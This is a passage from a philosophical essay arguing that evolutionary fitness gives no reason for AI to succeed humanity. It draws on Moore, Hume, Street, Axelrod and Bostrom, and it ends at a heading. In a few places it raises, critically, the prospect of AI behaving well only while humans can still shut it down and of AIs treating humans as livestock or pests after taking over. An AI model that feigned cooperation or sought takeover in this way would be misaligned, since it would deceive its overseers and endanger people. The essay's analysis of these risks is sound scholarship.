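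He also thought that coming later in history does not have "as such any tendency to make an act right". Later acts may tend to promote a wider good, because people have gradually come to care about more than their own families. If so, those acts are right because of the good they do. Similarly, calling AI our successor implies that it comes after us, but not that it will be an improvement.

### Does the argument beg the question?

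Philosophers have attacked the open-question argument for over a century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) surveys the main objections. In 1939 the American philosopher William Frankena charged Moore with begging the question. Moore assumes that "pleasure is good" is more than a tautology, but a person who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks it is one. By treating the question as open, Moore therefore assumes that the definition is wrong.

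Moore could reply that the sentence doesn't look like a tautology, but a correct definition needn't look like one. Many people use "circle" competently for years before they learn that a circle is the set of points in a plane at a fixed distance from a centre. Perhaps "good" also has a definition that would surprise us.

The usual answer is that a correct definition stops being surprising once we have thought about it. Nobody who has learned a little geometry can seriously wonder whether a circle's points lie at different distances from its centre. "Good" seems different, because people can reflect on "good" and "pleasant" for as long as they like and still dispute whether pleasure is good.

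Whether "fitter" means "better" has, if anything, become a more open question. Biologists now define fitness precisely, but understanding the definition doesn't incline anyone to say that a resistant virus has become better in a sense that gives its host reason to welcome the change. Spencer chose the word because it didn't mean "better". So Frankena's charge may be a serious problem for Moore's general claim that no definition of "good" in natural terms can succeed, but it does little to support defining "better" as "fitter".

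In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, the logician A. N. Prior held that Moore had exposed "an inconsistency into which some naturalists have fallen", but had not disproved naturalism. An advocate of AI succession could easily fall into an inconsistency of this kind. Suppose she says that by "better" she means "fitter" and nothing else. She is free to use the word that way, but then "AI will be better than us" means only that AI will leave more copies, and we have no more reason to welcome it than before she redefined the word. If she replies that we should of course prefer what is better, we can substitute her own definition, and her claim becomes that we should prefer whatever is fitter. That is the bridge premise she was supposed to be defending, so her definition alone doesn't justify the recommendation that normally goes with the word "better".

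### Could goodness turn out to be fitness?

A more sophisticated defender would give up the claim that "better" means "fitter". Since the 1970s many philosophers have objected that Moore confused concepts with properties. People understood the word "water" for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and "Is water H₂O?" was an open question until experiments showed that the two concepts pick out the same substance. Perhaps "good" and "fit" also pick out the same property. If so, our ability to wonder whether the fitter AI is better shows only that we haven't discovered this yet.

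This objection is much harder to answer than Frankena's, and it may well defeat Moore's argument as a general proof. Moore's defenders reply that goodness is not like water. Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water has a gap that a discovery can fill. Water is, roughly, whatever stuff explains the behaviour of what we find in lakes and rivers, and chemists discovered that this stuff is H₂O. The concept of goodness doesn't seem to have such a gap.

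Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet where people use "good" much as we do, except that a different natural property explains their use of it. If "good" worked like "water", then when we called something good and they called it not good, we would just be talking about different things. But it seems we would be disagreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nothing like a consensus on these questions. Some philosophers still use Moore's argument, and others think the objections have refuted it.

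We can assess the claim about fitness without settling this dispute. Even if the objectors are right that goodness is some natural property, we would still need a reason to think that property is fitness rather than, say, happiness. Chemists had reasons for identifying water with H₂O. Passing an electric current through water yields hydrogen and oxygen in a constant proportion, and burning hydrogen in oxygen yields water. They could also rule out the claim that water is alcohol, because water doesn't burn.

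Equating goodness with fitness conflicts with moral judgments we are fairly confident about. The malaria parasite is extremely fit and kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young children. A conqueror who massacres the men of a city and fathers children by its women may leave more descendants than any of those men would have. If goodness were fitness, malaria would be a great good and the massacre would have made the conqueror a better person. A theory of goodness can correct some of our moral opinions, as chemistry corrected some opinions about water, but if it overturns nearly all of them, it is hard to see why we should call it a theory of goodness.

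Fitness also has the wrong structure to be intrinsic value, because it depends on a variant's rivals and surroundings. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature and not on its relations to other things, which would rule fitness out. Some philosophers reject Moore's principle with some reason, since a pleasure may be worse when it is taken in someone else's pain. But it would still be odd for a contented life to lose value because a competitor on another continent had started breeding faster.

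A defender can accept all these consequences and say, without contradiction, that malaria is better than the children it kills. But she would then have to explain why anyone should want what is better in this sense to win.

### If morality itself evolved

The best reply to Huxley starts from the bolder claim in his lecture, that morality fights against nature, and doesn't try to define goodness as fitness. The claim startled many readers because it came from the leading champion of Darwin's theory, and Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought it had the air of "something like a palinode", meaning a recantation. Spencer objected in a letter to the press. Leslie Stephen, the critic and historian of ideas, replied more fully that August, as did the American philosopher John Dewey five years later. All three believed that conscience, sympathy and law are products of evolution. If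 so, the fittest members of a society may be the cooperative ones, and fitness and goodness would again coincide.

In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, Stephen argues that every species depends on others through what he calls tacit alliances, so the struggle for existence has never been a war of each against all. If wolves ate all the sheep, they would starve. There are alliances within a species too. A bird that deserts her nest escapes many dangers, but if every bird did so, the species wouldn't last a generation. On Stephen's account, human morality extends these alliances from the family to the tribe and then to the modern state. People first keep the peace out of prudence, and later come to care about one another's happiness for its own sake. A more just and harmonious society is also better organised, so it tends to hold its own against others.

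In *Evolution and Ethics*, Dewey (1898) questioned what "fit" means. Huxley had compared civilisation to a garden, which the gardener must defend against the weeds that nature favours. Dewey replied that the gardener's soil, water and sunlight are also parts of nature, so the gardener is using one part of nature to control another. He added that if fitness depends on the conditions, as Huxley said, then we have to count all of them. People now live in societies, where other people's habits, demands and ideals are a large part of the environment. The ruthlessness that helps a tiger survive would get a person imprisoned. Dewey concluded that "the unfit is practically the anti-social."

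Dewey imagines a leader in an early tribe who refuses to let the weak and the old be killed, even though natural selection would supposedly eliminate them. The leader admits that looking after them uses up food and energy, but says it will also teach the tribe to plan ahead and make its members loyal to one another, until no rival without such bonds can withstand it.

Stephen and Dewey seem to me to have the stronger argument about the history of morality. Huxley conceded in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic one, as the governor that regulates a steam engine is part of the engine. Later work on how cooperation evolves supports the general idea that helping others can benefit the helper.

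But it doesn't follow that being good and being fit are the same. Dewey says that the leader's policy "would pay in the struggle for existence as well as be morally commendable". The words "as well as" join two separate recommendations. If caring for the old had slightly reduced the tribe's chances against its neighbours, would it have been right to kill the old? Anyone who thinks that killing them would have become more tempting but not right is treating goodness and fitness as different.

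Stephen comes close to accepting the harsher answer. He says he would entirely reject any rule of conduct that could be shown to weaken the vitality of the race, and that charity which fosters a "degraded class" is immoral. But he admits that the fitter population is not always the more admirable one. If we rank populations by intellect, he says, a "lower" one might drive out a "higher" one because it can live on less.

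Dewey's version has a different weakness, which is that it depends heavily on the society people happen to live in, because he counts a society's existing ideals among the conditions they must fit. By this test, an abolitionist in a slave state is anti-social. Dewey could answer that conditions change, that fitness includes readiness for the change, and that the abolitionist was fit for the society that was coming. That was true in the American case, but this answer makes whether she was right depend on who later won. If the slave states had won the Civil War and kept slavery for another five hundred years, she would have been just as right, even though she would have been unfit by Dewey's test the whole time.

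Stephen's essay also shows where linking fitness to merit can lead. He asks whether it is better for a country to contain "a million red men or twenty millions of civilised whites", and plainly expects his readers to choose the whites. He calls the methods of the Spanish and English colonisers detestable but doesn't question the displacement itself. He wants the more civilised to replace the less civilised humanely, and ends by speaking of suppressing the unfit "as gently as might be". A person can oppose cruelty and still assume that the winners deserved the land. Advocates of a peaceful AI succession could make the same mistake, because even a gentle replacement needs a justification.

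The cooperative argument has a more specific problem when applied to AI. Cooperation benefits parties when they need each other, or can at least hurt each other. Stephen's examples show what happens when one side is much stronger. People keep sheep because they want mutton, and they exterminate wolves and snakes as thoroughly as they can. He even argues that the pig "makes a good bargain", because without the demand for bacon there would be hardly any pigs. AIs might cooperate admirably among themselves and still treat humans as we treat pigs or, if they had no use for us, as we treat wolves.

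For now, helpfulness makes an AI system fitter, because people still choose which systems to copy. But Dewey stresses that traits suited to old conditions can become useless or harmful when conditions change. If AI systems stopped depending on people, helping people would no longer make them fitter. They might still help us if their designers had managed to make them care about us for our own sake, but natural selection would not help preserve that behaviour.

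## Can a duty be derived from the facts of evolution?

An advocate of AI succession can argue about duties instead of redefining "better". She might argue that fitter variants replace their rivals, that advanced AI will be fitter than human beings, and that human beings therefore ought to make way for it. She uses words in their ordinary senses, and both premises could be true, but the conclusion contains an "ought" that appears in neither premise.

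### Hume's complaint

David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complained that moral writers constantly derived duties from facts. They would begin by proving that God exists or by making observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then, without warning, every sentence would contain an "ought". Hume thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who introduces it should explain how it can follow from sentences of a different kind, which "seems altogether inconceivable". He believed that a little attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

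Hume asks for an explanation but doesn't quite say that nobody could give one. Later philosophers turned his remark into Hume's Law, the principle that non-moral premises never entail a moral conclusion. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums it up in the slogan "No-Ought-From-Is".

Hume's point is about inference, whereas Moore's charge against Spencer was about whether goodness is the same property as being more evolved. Suppose goodness turned out to be happiness, as water turned out to be H₂O. Moore would be wrong, but Hume could still be right. Someone who knows only that a glass contains water can't deduce by logic alone that it contains H₂O, because she also needs the chemists' discovery as a premise. Someone who knows only that a policy makes people happy would likewise need the premise that goodness is happiness to deduce that the policy is good. So an advocate of succession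 who stops defining "better" as "fitter" can answer Moore, but she still has to answer Hume.

### Prior's New Zealanders

Hume's Law looks obvious, but as usually stated it is false. A. N. Prior, who had earlier defended it, published counterexamples in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book of that name by the philosopher Gillian Russell, presents the most famous of them as a pair of arguments:

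- Tea-drinking is common in England. So either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Tea-drinking is not common in England. Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tea-drinkers argument is valid because a true statement stays true when we add "or" and any other statement. The other argument is valid because it gives two alternatives and rules one out, so the remaining one must be true.

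Prior then asks whether the "either … or" sentence is a moral one. If it is, the argument from common tea-drinking draws a moral conclusion from a plain fact about England. If it isn't, the argument from uncommon tea-drinking has no moral premises, yet it reaches the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, Hume's Law has an exception.

An advocate of succession can construct the same kind of argument: AI will outcompete humanity, so either AI will outcompete humanity or humanity ought to stand aside. This argument is valid, and its conclusion contains an "ought". But to derive a duty to stand aside from that conclusion, she would also need the premise that AI will *not* outcompete humanity, which contradicts the forecast she started with. Prior's trick shows that philosophers had stated Hume's Law carelessly, but it can't establish what anyone ought to do.

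### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle offered a more natural counterexample in 1964, and it is harder to dismiss because people really do acquire duties in the way he describes:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars".
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
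5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Line 1 reports noises Jones made, and line 5 states what he ought to do. Searle allowed for further assumptions, such as that Jones wasn't acting in a play and that Smith hasn't released him from the promise. But he thought these were factual too, and that the remaining steps follow from what promising is.

The standard reply, which R. M. Hare made the same year, is that the argument relies on an unstated moral premise when it moves from the promise to the obligation. An anthropologist could report that, under the rules of a local practice, anyone who says certain words counts as owing money. That report would describe the practice, but Jones really owes the money only if people ought to follow those rules. Similarly, the old code of duelling obliged a gentleman to fight when challenged, and we can describe that code accurately without believing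 that anybody ought to have followed it.

Searle could answer that almost everyone takes part in the practice of promising, unlike duelling today, and that a person who sincerely says "I promise" has already accepted its rules. That is fair, but it makes the duty depend on accepting an institution. Natural selection isn't an institution, and those who compete under it never agreed to any rules.

The word "inherit" can hide this difference. An heir has a claim to a house because there is a will and a legal system that enforces it. Someone who ends up with the house because everyone else in the street has died has no such claim. If AI "inherits" the future only in the sense of being what is left, calling this inheritance doesn't give it a claim to the future.

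### Russell's repair

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell repairs the law by treating it as one of several similar principles. Philosophers also hold that premises about particular things never entail a conclusion about everything, and that premises about the past and present never entail a conclusion about the future. Pigden shows that tricks like Prior's can be used against those principles too, yet nobody gives them up for that reason. Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) argues that the case for Hume's Law is as strong as the case for them.

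Her repair uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A moral standard picks out some of these worlds as ideal (she calls them "superb"). "X ought to happen" is true if X happens in every ideal world. She calls a sentence normative if we could turn it from true to false by changing only which worlds count as ideal. "Tea-drinking is common in England" isn't normative, because changing the moral standard doesn't affect how much tea the English drink. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, because it becomes false if we count a world with an unshot New Zealander as ideal.

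With Γ for a set of non-normative premises and φ for a normative conclusion, her result is:

Γ does not entail φ, unless φ stays true, given Γ, whichever worlds count as ideal.

To prove this, suppose the premises are true in some situation, and some change of standard would make the conclusion false. After that change, the premises are still true, because they don't depend on the standard, but the conclusion is false. So the premises don't entail the conclusion.

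This answers both of Prior's arguments. If tea-drinking is common in England, the "either … or" sentence is true under any moral standard, so it falls under the "unless" clause. If tea-drinking is uncommon, the sentence can be true only under a standard that condemns New Zealanders, so the premises of the second argument, taken together, are already normative.

To apply the result to succession, imagine only three possible worlds. Humans keep control in the first, AI takes over peacefully in the second, and AI takes over violently in the third. Suppose the forecast is right and AI will take over peacefully. AI ought to take over under a standard on which only the second world is ideal, but ought not to under a standard on which only the first is. The forecast is true in both cases, so it doesn't entail that AI ought to take over.

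The claim that succession is inevitable raises a complication. If human control is impossible, rather than just unlikely, we have to delete the world where humans stay in control. AI takes over in both remaining worlds, so it takes over in all the ideal ones, whatever the standard. "AI ought to take over" is then true, and the inference from strict necessity to "ought" is valid in the logic that Russell uses for "ought".

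This is much less than the advocate wants. "Ought" here means only that something happens even in the best available world, which is no more reason to be glad of a takeover than of the Sun's swelling. Whether the takeover ought to be peaceful still depends on the standard for judging which world is best. The inference also fails unless lasting human control is strictly impossible, not just unlikely.

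The "unless" clause also allows for the principle that "ought implies can". An ideal world must be possible, so no standard can create a duty to do the impossible.

### What the repaired principle leaves open

Even when repaired, Hume's Law shows only that the argument is invalid as stated. It doesn't show that AI ought *not* to inherit the future. If the advocate adds the premise that whatever is fitter ought to take over, her argument becomes valid, and the dispute is then over whether that premise is true. Calling the premise a fact about nature wouldn't make it descriptive, because it is true under some moral standards and false under others, so it is normative by Russell's test.

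Opponents of succession need a value premise too. "This AI would kill everyone, so nobody should build it" isn't valid until we add that killing everyone is wrong. Hardly anyone doubts that premise, but the success of the malaria parasite is reason enough to doubt the premise for succession, that the fitter ought to prevail.

The principle also doesn't imply that moral claims merely express feelings. Pigden points out that we can't deduce the future from the past either, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future are neither true nor false. People who forecast that AI will succeed us observe what computers have done so far and add a premise about how the trend will continue. We can ask them to defend that premise, just as we can ask an advocate of succession to defend a premise about what ought to happen.

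### Richards's evolved rule

Robert J. Richards, a historian of science, made perhaps the best attempt to cross the gap without adding a premise. His idea depends on the difference between a premise and a rule of inference. From "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", we conclude that the match is off, using a rule that logicians call *modus ponens*, which we don't list as a third premise. If we had to list it, we would need another rule for using the longer list, and then another, without end. So everyone has to rely on some rules that are not among the premises.

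Richards (1986) argues that evolution gave human beings moral rules of inference as well as logical ones. One of these rules lets us infer "I ought to perform x" from "Action x enhances the community good". If so, a woman who sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to try to save it is reasoning correctly by a rule that people evolved to use. On this account, she doesn't need an extra moral premise, just as we don't need an extra logical one to conclude that the match is off.

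One objection is that Richards relies on a predictive sense of "ought", as in "the kettle ought to have boiled by now". If people have evolved to help one another, biologists can predict that a bystander will usually help the child. But a man who walks on by has done something wrong, and the predictive "ought" implies only that his behaviour was unexpected.

The more damaging objection is Huxley's point that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Most of us have some tendency to reason from "he isn't one of us" to "I may treat him worse", and natural selection probably contributed to that tendency as well. If evolving to use a rule were enough to justify it, this rule would be justified too. Richards could say that only the rule about the community good is a moral rule, but then he is choosing between evolved rules by a moral standard, and he needed evolution to provide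 that standard. *Modus ponens* doesn't have this problem, because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion and would be just as reliable if we had all evolved to ignore it.

Even if Richards were right, his rule would do little to support the case for succession. It requires people to do what is good for their community, so an advocate of succession would have to show that handing the future to AI would be good for the community, not just that AI is fitter.

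### Is opposing AI an evolutionary mistake?

Evolution can also be a reason to distrust people who object to succession. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, comes close to this argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He suspects that recent progress in AI has triggered an old, evolved fear of strange and powerful rivals. He thinks the fear is misplaced here because future AIs are "literally our descendants". By "genes" he means whatever codes for behaviour, and he holds that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been cultural. He argues that AIs will pass on our genes because developers are now giving them a taste for things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. He concludes that fighting our descendants because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

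Hanson compares people who want to stop AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber those who stayed behind. He says that before any settlers exist, there are no rival groups to trigger an evolved hostility, only different kinds of possible descendants.

If he is right about all of this, a "huge evolutionary mistake" is something that reduces how much of ourselves we pass on, so calling something by that name is a claim about fitness. A couple who decide to have no children, and who leave no pupils or books behind, make such a mistake without necessarily doing anything wrong or foolish. Advice follows from the evolutionary mistake only if we also assume that people should want what their instincts evolved to promote.

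Hanson knows that this is optional. In a blog post, *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he describes a person who sees herself mainly as a product of natural selection. She regards everything in her that won't help her descendants as "a random error that you want to detect and reject". A person at the opposite extreme embraces every accident that shaped her, and most of us are somewhere in between. Hanson asks how anyone can choose where to draw the line. That question is about what to value, and knowing the history of our species isn't enough to answer it.

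One could push the suspicion further than Hanson does and argue that we have no reason to trust our values, because natural selection gave us whichever values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Our objections to being replaced depend on those values, so by this argument we have no ground for objecting to whatever selection produces next.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

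The most careful discussion of that starting point is the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). It begins by listing judgements that people in nearly all cultures accept, such as that we have reason to do what would help us survive, and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. We can imagine creatures who believed the opposite, or who thought they had reason to scream at anything purple. Natural selection explains why we aren't like that, because creatures who attacked their own children would have left few descendants.

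Street thinks selection influenced our considered judgements indirectly. In her view, it shaped more basic tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, and our judgements grew out of these under the influence of culture and reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances sometimes demanded killing another male's offspring, and our ethics would presumably be very different.

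She argues against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values or would value on reflection. She asks realists how the pressures of natural selection relate to these independent truths.

If they answer that there is no relation, Street compares us to people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. We could arrive only by luck. She argues that reflection won't correct our course, because we can only test some of our values against others, and selection has influenced them all. Most of our moral beliefs would then probably be false, which she regards as far-fetched.

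If realists say there is a relation between moral truths and the evolution of our moral beliefs, Street thinks they have to claim that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths, which she calls the tracking account. On the rival adaptive link account, moral judgements connected a situation with a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove. Ancestors who believed they should look after their children did so, and more of their children survived, whether or not the belief was true.

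Street prefers the adaptive link account because it is simpler and clearer and explains more. For instance, it explains the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse. On the tracking account, we would have to say either that outsiders really do matter less or that our moral perception mysteriously failed in this case.

### How realists and constructivists answer

Realists have replied in several ways. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

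Another reply compares ethics with astrophysics. We can do astrophysics because evolution gave us more general abilities, not because understanding stars helped our ancestors leave more children. Perhaps those general abilities also let us recognise moral truths. Street answers that such a specialised ability would be most unlikely to arise as a mere side effect, just as the human eye would be. The comparison is also weak because astronomers can check a theory against what they see through a telescope, and it isn't clear what the moral equivalent would be.

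A different realist strategy begins with a particular moral claim, such as that pleasure is usually good. If the claim is true, we arrived at a true belief without any special moral sense, because selection led animals to enjoy much of what kept them alive and led people to think well of what they enjoy. If the claim is false, our values are seriously mistaken, but learning that they evolved does not make the problem worse. Street could object that this strategy assumes the kind of judgement she is calling into question. Yet she says that all moral reflection has to start from some such judgement, so it is hard to see why only realists should be forbidden to do so.

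Street herself gives up realism and keeps our values. On her *constructivist* view, a judgement about a person's reasons is true if it would survive thorough scrutiny in light of everything else that person values. Evolution gave us many of the values we start from, but this isn't a problem for constructivism, because moral truth, on this view, depends on our attitudes. We can still be mistaken. A man who despises outsiders is wrong if his contempt wouldn't survive consistent scrutiny in light of his other values. Breaking our bones is still bad, even though natural selection is why we think so.

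### Debunking applies to both sides

Street's argument implies that our values are worthless only if we accept realism and also deny that selection had anything to do with moral truth. Street presents that combination as a reason to reject realism.

An advocate of succession who accepts the combination anyway can dismiss her opponents' horror at human extinction as just a product of natural selection, but her own admiration for intelligence, growth and complexity evolved too. If selection has made human value judgements in general untrustworthy, her judgement that the successor would be better is no more reliable than her opponents' judgement that it would be worse. She also loses her grounds for saying that we have no right to object, because that is a moral claim as well.

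The other options would not help her either. If selection made us fairly good at recognising moral truths, our objections deserve some weight. If moral truth depends on which of our values survive scrutiny, then an objection that survives it is sound, however we came to hold it.

An advocate could make a more promising argument by trying to discredit only our preference for our own kind. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad define evolutionary debunking arguments as holding that natural selection shaped "at least some of our values" in a way that discredits them. Selection plausibly favoured people who put their own group first, and many of us now reject that habit when the outsiders are human.

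This is a serious argument, and it would be a problem for anyone whose whole case against AI was that it isn't human. But favouring our own children has a similar evolutionary explanation, and few people conclude that parents should stop. The argument also doesn't address other objections, such as that billions of people don't want to die, or that the machines might feel nothing. And discrediting a bias against AI isn't a reason to favour AI. A judge who learns that she is prejudiced against a defendant should set the prejudice aside, but she still has to hear the evidence before she acquits him.

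### Love from a process that doesn't love

The reverse argument may rest on a simpler thought, that an amoral process can't produce anything with real moral authority. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI research, argues against this in his essay *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*. He describes natural selection as stupid and cruel. Elephants starve when their last teeth wear out, and nothing dulls the pain of a dying gazelle. Yet the same process produced mothers who love their adopted children and people who have died for their friends.

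Yudkowsky argues that selection never gave us its own "goal" of spreading genes, since our ancestors didn't know that genes existed. They evolved instead to care about things that had tended to go with reproductive success, including children, allies, fairness and beauty, and people now care about those things for their own sake. He thinks this history explains our love but doesn't make it any less real. If love exists at all, it must have begun somewhere, and what came before it was "something that is not love".

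This seems right, though limited. A woman who learns that she loves her son because of natural selection has learned something about how she came to love him. That makes him no less worth loving, and his welfare no less a reason for her to act. But Yudkowsky says that no argument for love or beauty would persuade a "ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values to begin with. His position is therefore closer to Street's constructivism than to realism, and a realist would find it incomplete.

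The reply also applies to machines. If blind selection could produce creatures who love, commercial competition might produce AIs who do, and the ugliness of that competition isn't enough to rule it out. But selection also produced cruelty, and both took hundreds of millions of years. Yudkowsky imagines distant descendants asking their parents why they can love, and the parents answering that they loved too and deliberately made their children able to.

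## Is winning evidence of being good?

Natural selection has produced both devoted parents and cruel predators, so an advocate of AI succession can't assume that whatever it produces is good. She could make the weaker claim that fitness tends to accompany goodness, as a fever tends to accompany an infection, even though the two aren't the same and fitness creates no duties. If so, an AI that outcompeted humanity would probably be a good successor, and its victory would be our evidence. G. E. Moore allowed that a person can hold this sort of view without committing any fallacy.

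Medieval courts treated winning as evidence of honesty when they settled disputes by combat. If God protects the honest party, the winner was probably telling the truth, but if God doesn't intervene, the duel only shows who fights better. A believer and a sceptic could draw different conclusions from the same fight because they disagree about what makes people win.

### How strong is the evidence?

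Suppose we think a candidate to be our AI successor is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good candidates win 60% of the time and bad ones 30%. Out of 100 candidates, 30 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones win. So 30 of the 45 winners are good, and learning that a candidate won should raise our confidence that it is good from one half to two thirds. If instead good candidates win 30% of the time and bad ones 60%, only 15 of the 45 winners are good, and a win should lower our confidence to one third.

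The general rule is a form of Bayes's theorem:

odds of "good" after a win = odds of "good" before × (chance that a good one wins / chance that a bad one wins)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 2 in the first case and ½ in the second. If it were 1, a win would be no evidence either way. The starting odds matter too. If only one candidate in ten were good, a win with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a candidate's chance of being good from 10% to about 18%, so most winners would still be bad.

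It is hard to treat winning as evidence of goodness while also believing that succession is inevitable. If a superintelligent machine would take over whatever its character, good and bad machines are equally certain to win, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Richard Sutton's forecast, for example, doesn't depend on whether the machines are kind. The more confident someone is in that forecast, the less she can learn about the winner's merits from its victory.

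The advocate therefore needs a reason to think that the contest favours good candidates. Winning a chess tournament is strong evidence of skill at chess, because strong players usually beat weak ones, but it is almost no evidence of honesty.

### Two contests with the same payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how much who wins depends on the contest. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0.

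Suppose that players meet at random, play once and never meet again. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator scores 3x on average, and a defector scores 5x + 1(1 − x), which is 1 + 4x. The defector's lead is 1 + x, which is positive for any x, so defectors always do better.

Now suppose that players leave copies in proportion to their scores, and defectors start as 1% of the population. Defectors make up about 12% of it after five generations, 75% after ten and 99.8% after thirteen. The more successful type spreads in every generation, yet the average score falls from nearly 3 towards 1, about a third of where it started.

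The result changes if each pair plays ten rounds. Some players always defect, and others use a strategy called tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the other player did in the previous round. Over ten rounds, they score:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat scores | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection scores | 14 | 10 |

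A constant defector scores 5 points against tit-for-tat in the first round, but only 1 in each of the other nine. If a fraction p of the population plays tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat players average 9 + 21p points and constant defectors average 10 + 4p. Tit-for-tat therefore does better when p is greater than 1/17, or about 6%. Above that threshold it keeps spreading, and the average score rises towards 30.

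A tit-for-tat player who meets someone only once cooperates, because there is no earlier move to copy. So the same two types compete for the same payoffs in both contests. If we call the cooperative type "good", winning is evidence of being bad when players meet once, and of being good when they meet repeatedly and tit-for-tat is common enough. This supports John Dewey's reply to Huxley that cooperation can be fit, but only where conditions reward it.

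Even in the ten-round contest, a player who follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 32 against a tit-for-tat player, more than the 30 that tit-for-tat players earn from each other. Once such players are common, a player does better by defecting from the ninth round, then from the eighth, and so on. Nine rounds of good behaviour are therefore poor evidence about a player who knows when the game will end. The same worry applies to an AI system that behaves well while people can still shut it down.

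### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament to see which strategies would do well against opponents designed by experts. Psychologists, economists, mathematicians, sociologists and political scientists submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of about 504 points per match. Two programs that always cooperated would have earned 600 each, and two that always defected would have earned 200.

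Axelrod then held a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the results of the first. On his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, he recalls that it drew 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists, and that tit-for-tat, the simplest entry in the first tournament, won again. This time the matches had no fixed length, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round.

Programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places in the first tournament and 14 of the top 15 in the second. Tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent in a match, since it never defects more often than the other player does. It still came first overall because it and its partners scored well, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

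Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common over many generations. A program called Harrington, the only one in the second tournament's top 15 that would defect first, spread for a while by exploiting programs that cooperated too readily. As those programs died out, Harrington had none left to exploit and died out too, so its success in the early generations was a poor guide to which program would win.

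These results are encouraging, but they depended heavily on which programs entered. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its leniency. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

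Axelrod also found mathematically that a small cluster of reciprocators is enough to start cooperation among egoists. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat players do better than the constant defectors around them if more than 1 in 21 of their matches are with other tit-for-tat players, even if they make up a tiny share of the population.

Reciprocity can start small and spread widely, but it works only between players who will meet again and can reward or punish each other. It also has little to do with moral goodness. Companies in a price-fixing cartel can play tit-for-tat with one another while cheating their customers.

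### What selection could remove

A contest that rewards cooperation might still eliminate other things we value. Perfectly cooperative agents might be joyless, or not conscious at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which challenges the idea that evolution tends to produce more worthwhile forms of life.

In one of his scenarios, human minds run as software. One such person might replace her own arithmetic with a faster program, and later do the same with her negotiating and planning. Each replacement makes her more productive, and people who refuse fall behind. Eventually the most competitive arrangement may be a collection of specialised modules with nobody there to experience anything. The resulting society could be more complex and intelligent than ours, yet contain no being whose welfare matters.

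In the other scenario, agents do nothing but work. Humour, music, play and conversation take time, and Bostrom suggests that some of these activities benefited our ancestors because they showed ability in ways that were hard to fake. A good joke, for example, showed a quick mind. If digital agents could check one another's abilities directly, they would have no need to spend time on such displays.

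Even a small reproductive disadvantage can matter. Suppose that enjoying life makes agents leave 1% fewer copies per generation, and that agents who never rest start as 1% of the population. The agents who never rest would make up half the population after about 457 generations. That would take more than 11,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than nine years with software that replaced itself weekly.

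Bostrom's scenarios are possibilities rather than forecasts. Play might make digital minds more inventive, and then selection would preserve it. But if enjoyment made them less competitive, winning that contest would be evidence that the winner had less in its life worth having. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be worldwide coordination to change which agents prospered, and that people would have to arrange it before agents who didn't care about such things became too powerful.

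### Hendrycks on selfish AIs

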